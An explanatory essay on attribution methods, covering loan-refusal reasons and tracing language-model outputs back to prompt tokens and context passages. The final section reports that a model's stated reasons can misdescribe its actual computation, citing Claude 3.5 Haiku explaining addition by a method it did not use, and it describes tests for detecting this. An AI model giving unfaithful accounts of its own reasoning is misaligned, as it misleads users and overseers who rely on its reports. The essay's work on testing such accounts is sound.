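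Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one separately doesn't always work. If a lender applies a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so each factor appears to have no effect. Shapley values split the penalty between them, which is more sensible. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't propose a replacement rule. They argue that dividing up joint effects is a reasonable way to account for a difference in scores, but that the lender still has to justify using the resulting shares to decide what to disclose. The commentary doesn't settle whether that use is justified, because it doesn't require lenders to measure each factor's contribution.

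The difficulty arises even when factors don't interact. Suppose a lender adds up an applicant's shortfalls and refuses anyone whose total is above 0.5. One applicant has shortfalls of 1.0 for credit history, 0.8 for debt and 0.6 for recent inquiries, for a total of 2.4. Relative to a reference applicant with no shortfalls, the Shapley values for her total equal her shortfalls, so a notice with two reasons would list credit history and debt. If she corrected both completely, her total would be 0.6 and the lender would refuse her again.

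Any one shortfall is enough for the refusal, so there are three minimal sufficient subsets with one feature each. The only contrastive set contains all three features. The table shows how this changes with the threshold, assuming a shortfall can't go below 0.

| The lender refuses above | Minimal sufficient subsets | Minimal contrastive sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | credit history; debt; inquiries | all three together |
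| 1.5 | credit history and debt; credit history and inquiries | credit history; debt and inquiries |
| 2.0 | all three together | credit history; debt; inquiries |

The Shapley values are the same in every row because they divide up the score and do not depend on the threshold. At a threshold of 2.0, correcting any one shortfall is enough, but at 0.5 all three must improve. The notice with two reasons would be the same in both cases.

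A sufficient subset does depend on the threshold, but it can mislead a loan applicant just as badly. With a threshold of 0.5, a lender could truthfully tell her that her credit inquiries were enough to refuse her. She might then stop applying for credit for a year, and the lender would refuse her again because of her credit history and debt.

With only three shortfalls, the lender can list them all, since the commentary suggests a limit of four. But an applicant with six shortfalls of 0.6 would still have a total of 1.2 after correcting the four on her notice. Even a complete list doesn't show whether an applicant has to correct one of the shortfalls or all of them. The commentary doesn't require lenders to explain this, but it doesn't prohibit adding a sentence such as "Each of these was enough for the refusal by itself."

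## Explaining text that a language model has generated

A lender's model gives each applicant one score, so it is clear which prediction needs explaining. A language model that drafts the letter to the applicant makes hundreds of predictions. It writes one token at a time (a token is a word or piece of a word), and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If $x$ is the prompt, the text that the model receives, and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens it writes, then

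$$p(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Someone who asks why the model wrote something could be asking about one factor in this product or about all of them. The earlier tokens are also part of both the answer and the input, so it isn't obvious whether they can count as an explanation.

### Five choices

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that an attribution for generated text has no fixed meaning until someone specifies five things:

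- the output to explain, such as one word or the whole answer;
- the score that represents this output, such as its probability;
- what stays fixed while the method varies the rest;
- which features can receive attribution;
- the process by which the model generates text.

Nguyen's example is the prompt 'Translate to French: "The dog is black."', to which the model answers "Le chien est noir." The choices lead to at least three different questions:

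| | What helped predict "noir"? | Which prompt words explain "noir"? | Which prompt words explain the whole answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | "noir" | "noir" | "Le chien est noir" |
| Score | log-probability of "noir" | log-probability of "noir" | sum of the tokens' log-probabilities |
| Fixed | nothing | "Le chien est" | the whole French sentence |
| Can receive attribution | prompt and "Le chien est" | prompt | prompt |
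| Process | left to right | left to right | left to right |

Fixed words remain in the input, but the method doesn't vary them or give them any attribution. Nguyen applied integrated gradients to all three questions. For the first, most of the attribution went to "Le chien est", because those words help predict what comes next. For the second, it went mainly to "black".

The process is the same in all three columns, but some language models don't generate text from left to right. A diffusion language model can start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several rounds, in any order. For the prompt "The capital of France is", we could then ask which round determined that the answer would be "Paris" rather than another capital.

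### Credit for the model's own words

Nguyen measured how much attribution a model's own words receive when the method lets them receive any. The test used OLMoE-1B-7B and 120 factual questions, with answers of at most 16 tokens. In absolute value, 29% of the attribution went to the earlier tokens of the answer, 25% to the question, 10% to the system prompt (the general instructions that come before the question) and 36% to formatting tokens.

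The question may still have had a large effect on the answer. These numbers explain how the model predicted each next token from everything before it, including words that it may have written because of the question. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding from such numbers that the question had little to do with the answer. Suppose a model summarises a document and adds a false claim. The words just before the claim receive most of the attribution and the document receives little, so a developer decides that the document wasn't the cause and changes how the model chooses its words. But the model might have misread a sentence in the document. To find that sentence, the developer should keep the summary up to the false claim fixed and divide the attribution among the words of the document.

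Keeping the earlier answer tokens fixed also changed how the prompt tokens ranked. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.63 with the old one, and the two shared only 56% of their top five tokens on average.

Some of this change may come from the method rather than the question. When Nguyen explained the logarithm of a token's probability instead of the probability itself, the rankings differed even more, with a correlation of 0.47. The gradients of these two scores rank the features identically at any single input, but integrated gradients averages the gradients at many inputs, giving those inputs different weights for each score.

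OLMoE is also a difficult model for integrated gradients. Each of its mixture-of-experts layers sends a token to a few of many small sub-networks, and this selection can change abruptly along the line from the baseline to the input. Gradients don't capture the resulting jumps in the score. If the score were 0 for the first half of the line and 1 for the second, the gradient would be 0 on both halves, and the attributions would add up to 0 instead of 1. On 60 of the questions, the sum of the attributions differed from the true change in score by a median of 47%, even with 200 steps. Keeping the selection of sub-networks fixed reduced this error to 17%. The rankings still beat random ones, which are easy to beat, for 91% of tokens in a deletion test and 78% in an insertion test.

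Nguyen's general point doesn't depend on the exact percentages, which would probably be different for long answers or other methods.

Keeping the earlier words fixed has a disadvantage too. The answer ends in "noir" rather than "noire" because "chien" is masculine, and the model wrote "chien" because the prompt says "dog". With "Le chien est" fixed, the explanation leaves out the influence that "dog" had through "chien".

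### Tracing an answer to its context

Many systems give a language model documents to use when it answers. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use the term context attribution for finding the parts of those documents that led the model to write something. Their method treats each sentence as a feature and works much like LIME:

1. Delete a random selection of the sentences, keeping each with probability one half.
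2. Calculate the probability $f(v)$ that the model would write its original answer from what is left, where $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ remains and 0 if not. The model doesn't write a new answer.
3. Repeat this for other random selections, then fit a linear formula to the log-odds of the answer:

$$\ln\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i.$$

The weights $w_i$ are the attribution. A penalty on large weights sets most of them to 0, which is appropriate because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, a question about the weather in Antarctica came with 98 sentences, two of which were mainly responsible for the answer. Scoring 32 altered versions was enough to fit an accurate formula, while removing the sentences one at a time would have taken 98 runs.

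Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. One test deletes the highest-ranked sentences and measures how far the log-probability of the answer falls, which is comprehensiveness on a logarithmic scale. The other compares the predicted and actual effects of random deletions. They report that ContextCite effectively finds the sentences responsible for the answer, but neither test measures sufficiency, because that would require keeping only those sentences.

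In another of their experiments, the model answered questions again using only the most relevant parts of the context, and its answers improved on several benchmarks. But where an answer improved, it had changed, so the selected text wasn't sufficient for the original answer.

### Influence through earlier sentences

ContextCite can also explain one statement within an answer. When it does, it keeps the earlier part of the answer fixed, so it misses influence that passes through that part, like that of "dog" through "chien". *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) proposes a method called CAGE that includes this influence. CAGE starts with any attribution method and measures how much each sentence of the answer drew on every sentence before it, in both the prompt and the answer. It sets negative numbers to 0 and scales the rest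 to add up to 1. It then passes the credit of each earlier answer sentence back to the sentences which that sentence drew on, until all the credit has reached the prompt.

For example, suppose the prompt is "A box holds 4 pens. Anna buys 3 boxes. How many pens are left if she gives away 2?" and the model answers "The boxes hold 12 pens. She has 10 left." Suppose also that 0.7 of the influence on the final sentence comes from the sentence about 12 pens and 0.3 from the question, and that the influence on the sentence about 12 pens comes equally from the first two sentences of the prompt. CAGE then assigns 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 to each of these two sentences and 0.3 to the question. A method that counts only the prompt's direct influence on the final sentence discards the 0.7 and credits only the question.

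If $A_{ij}$ is the share that sentence $i$ drew from sentence $j$, the total influence is

$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1},$$

where $A^2$ covers influence through one intermediate sentence, $A^3$ through two, and so on.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on maths problems with irrelevant sentences inserted. They counted a relevant sentence as covered if its share of the credit was between half and one and a half times an equal share. With three relevant sentences, the range is 0.17 to 0.5, so CAGE covers all three in the example about the pens and the direct method covers none. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of the 20 combinations of five attribution methods and four models. With single removals on Llama 3 8B, it raised average coverage from 0.26 to 0.44, which still left more than half of the relevant sentences outside the range. The measure assumes that every relevant sentence should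 receive a similar amount of credit, but the model may not have relied on them equally.

In deletion tests on three datasets, CAGE scored better in all 80 comparisons, though sometimes only slightly (0.184 against 0.185 in one case, where lower is better). The average improvement was 16% on the maths problems and 11% on the other two datasets.

Walker and Ewetz present CAGE as a simplified way to trace influence, not as a description of the model's internal computation. This simplification can give credit to irrelevant sentences. If the prompt also included "The pens are blue", and the model generated "The boxes hold 12 blue pens", the sentence about the colour would get some credit for that statement. CAGE would count 70% of this credit towards the final answer, although the colour is irrelevant to the subtraction.

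### Closed models

These methods need the probabilities that a model gives to its words, and companies that sell access to a model may provide only its text. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, train a substitute instead. They collect prompts and answers from the closed model and train a network to give a low number, called the energy, to prompt and answer sentences that belong together, and a high one to mismatched sentences. They then train a second network to select the prompt sentences $S$ behind a chosen part $y$ of the answer, by minimising

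$$E(x_S, y) - E(x_{\bar S}, y) + \lambda |S|,$$

where $x_{\bar S}$ contains the sentences it didn't select. (During training, the selection uses weights between 0 and 1, and their sum takes the place of $|S|$.) The first term rewards a selection that fits the answer, the second penalises leaving out sentences that fit it, and the third keeps the selection short.

The method's reported attribution quality is competitive with that of other methods on conversational answers and factual writing. Once trained, the selector needs no further access to the closed model, so each explanation takes little computation.

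However, the selected sentences are sufficient for the substitute, which may not behave like the closed model. A prompt sentence can fit the answer well without having influenced it, and Rezaee and colleagues accept that their method doesn't establish causes. For an important answer, it would be worth checking whether the closed model still gives the same answer when it is given only the selected sentences.

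### When is a cited passage enough?

A citation can identify a passage that caused the model to write something, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues call contributive attribution, or a passage that supports what the model wrote, which they call corroborative attribution. If a lender's chatbot misreads a rule and tells an applicant that she can never reapply, the rule caused the statement but doesn't support it. A search for causes should find the rule, while a search for supporting passages might find nothing.

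Neither kind of citation shows that the model would give the same answer from the cited passage alone, as a sufficient subset requires. ContextCite's weights don't show this either, because two passages can get identical weights whether either one is enough on its own or the model needs both. The Shapley values for "nice, really nice" have the same limitation.

Removing one passage at a time does distinguish these cases, but if either passage is enough, both get 0, as the two "nice"s did. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) gives an algorithm that estimates the effects of all the single removals to within an error $\varepsilon$, in a number of runs proportional to $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$. The number of runs doesn't grow with the number of passages, so the saving could be large for long documents. But when either of two passages is enough, both would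 still get estimates close to 0.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, test sufficiency directly. They measure how often the model answers correctly with all the passages, with none, with only the highest-ranked ones, and with all except those. Then

$$\text{utility} = \frac{a_{\text{top}} - a_{\text{none}}}{a_{\text{all}} - a_{\text{none}}}, \qquad \text{removal impact} = \frac{a_{\text{all}} - a_{\text{rest}}}{a_{\text{all}} - a_{\text{none}}},$$

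where each $a$ is an accuracy. Utility measures sufficiency, and removal impact measures necessity. If a model is right 40% of the time with no passages, 80% with all of them, 70% with only the top passage and 75% without it, the utility is 0.75 and the removal impact is 0.125. The top passage provides most of the benefit, but the others can nearly replace it.

For Llama 3 8B, the results were:

| Method | Utility, top passage | Removal impact, top passage | Utility, top three | Removal impact, top three |
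|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| TokenShapley | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| AttriBoT | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| TracLLM | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.38 |

No method's top passage recovered more than half of the benefit of the full context, so a system that cites one passage will often cite too little. Some of the figures look noisy. TracLLM's removal impact fell from 0.75 for one passage to 0.38 for three, although removing three passages should usually have at least as much effect as removing one of them.

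These are averages over many questions, and they count only correct answers. A passage that led the model to a wrong answer adds nothing to the utility, although it could be what a user needs to see. An explanation of a single answer should use the model's own answer for the comparison, whether or not it is correct.

### Answers the model already knew

A model may also have learned the answer in training. Trinh and colleagues give the example of a document which says that the command `df.append()` works in version 1 of the programming library pandas. If the model has already learned this, deleting the document barely changes its answer, so the document gets a low score, just as an irrelevant document would.

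To study this, they built a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. Each question came with material from six passages, three from texts used to fine-tune the model and three from texts kept out of that training. They compared each method's ranking of the passages before and after fine-tuning, using a measure that gives most weight to the top of the ranking and equals 1 for identical rankings. For Llama 3 8B, the four methods scored between 0.36 and 0.43, while two random rankings of six passages would average about 0.3.

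Trinh and colleagues regard this as a failure, because they think a passage that supports the answer should keep its credit whether or not the model has learned the same fact. Cohen-Wang and colleagues want context attribution to give the context no credit if the model answers from what it learned in training. Both views are reasonable, because the researchers want the attribution score for different purposes. Someone checking whether the claim about `df.append()` is true needs the document, but someone asking whether the answer depended on the document should learn that it didn't.

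If the model gives the same answer with no documents, the smallest sufficient subset is empty. Any single document is then also sufficient, so sufficiency is no reason to cite it. Trinh and colleagues' utility measure partly avoids this problem by subtracting the model's accuracy without passages, but it can't be calculated when the passages don't improve accuracy.

Deletion also can't show whether the model used a passage it didn't need. Changing the passage is more informative. If we edit the document to say that `df.append()` doesn't work in version 1, and the model's answer changes accordingly, the model used the document. If the answer stays the same, the model probably relied on what it learned in training.

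### Training on the masked inputs

For ordinary language models, an input with missing words may be out of distribution, so its score can be misleading. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid a blank or placeholder by averaging over the tokens that could have stood in the same position. The attribution of prompt token $i$ to an answer $r$ is

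$$\phi_i = \ln \frac{p(r \mid x)}{\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{-i})\, p(r \mid x_{i \to v})},$$

where $v$ runs over every token the model knows, $p(v \mid x_{-i})$ is the probability of finding $v$ in that position given the rest of the prompt, and $x_{i \to v}$ is the prompt with $v$ put there.

Suppose the model gives "noir" a probability of 0.95 if the prompt contains "black" and 0.01 if it contains any other colour. If "black" has a probability of 0.2 given the rest of the prompt, the average probability of "noir" is 0.198 and "black" gets an importance score of 1.57. If the rest of the prompt makes "black" easy to guess, with a probability of 0.9, the average is 0.856 and the score is only 0.10. A word that repeats information from elsewhere in the prompt will therefore seem unimportant, even if the model uses it.

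In August 2026, the company Guide Labs proposed training language models to handle missing words from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a diffusion model called Steerling-8B. During training, a mask token replaces a random share of each text, from almost none to almost all, and the model learns to predict the missing tokens. The model therefore learns to treat the mask token as missing information, which makes the token a natural baseline for explanations. Hase and colleagues tested this remedy on classifiers, and Guide Labs applied it to the whole training of a language model.

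For attributions to the input, the team uses integrated gradients with the mask token as the baseline. Only the two ends of the path from the mask to the real word seem to be states the model was trained on, although the team describes the whole path that way. In training, each position holds either a whole word or a mask, never a mixture such as 30% word and 70% mask. Replacing words with the mask token fits the training better, and is also how we would test a sufficient subset. In Nguyen's paper, attributions from integrated gradients on Steerling with an all-zero baseline still missed 18% of the change in score after 256 steps.

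Steerling also has a layer that splits the score of each output token into contributions from concepts:

$$\text{score} = \text{named concepts} + \text{unnamed concepts} + \text{remainder}.$$

The named concepts come from a library of more than 33,000, which the team built by labelling text automatically. Because the split is exact, anyone can see how much a named concept added to the score. The team also measures the share of the score's total magnitude that comes from the concept layer. This share includes the unnamed concepts, so a high share doesn't mean people can understand most of the prediction.

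Madsen and colleagues mainly present evidence that these changes reduce performance only slightly. They trained Steerling-8B on about 1.35 trillion tokens, and its average benchmark results were within about 10% of those of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller experiments, they compared left-to-right and diffusion models with and without the concept layer. The layer only slightly affected how performance improved with computation, and they found no sign that it reduced performance more at larger scales. The concepts scored better on their measures as the models grew.

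This supports the claim that a language model can include a concept layer and still perform well. It provides less evidence about explanations that point to the input, because the experiments isolate the effect of the concept layer, not of training on masked text, and all four of the team's interpretability measures concern concepts. A direct test would compare how well attributions predict the effect of masking words in Steerling and in a similar model that was not trained on masked text.

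### Reasons the model writes itself

People can also ask a language model why it gave an answer. The reply is new text rather than part of the input, so we can't test it by keeping the reason and masking everything else. Madsen and colleagues point out that ordinary training doesn't ensure that such text reflects the computation behind the answer. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 described the schoolbook method, but the model had computed the sum differently. We can test a stated reason by changing the part of the input it mentions. If the stated reason for recommending against a loan is a missed payment, we can remove the missed payment and see whether the recommendation changes. We can also add a hint that changes the model's answer and check whether its explanation mentions the hint. If the model writes its reasoning before its answer, that reasoning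 is part of the input by the time it answers, so we can delete or alter it and see whether the answer changes. This test doesn't work for a reason written after the answer, which can't have influenced it.
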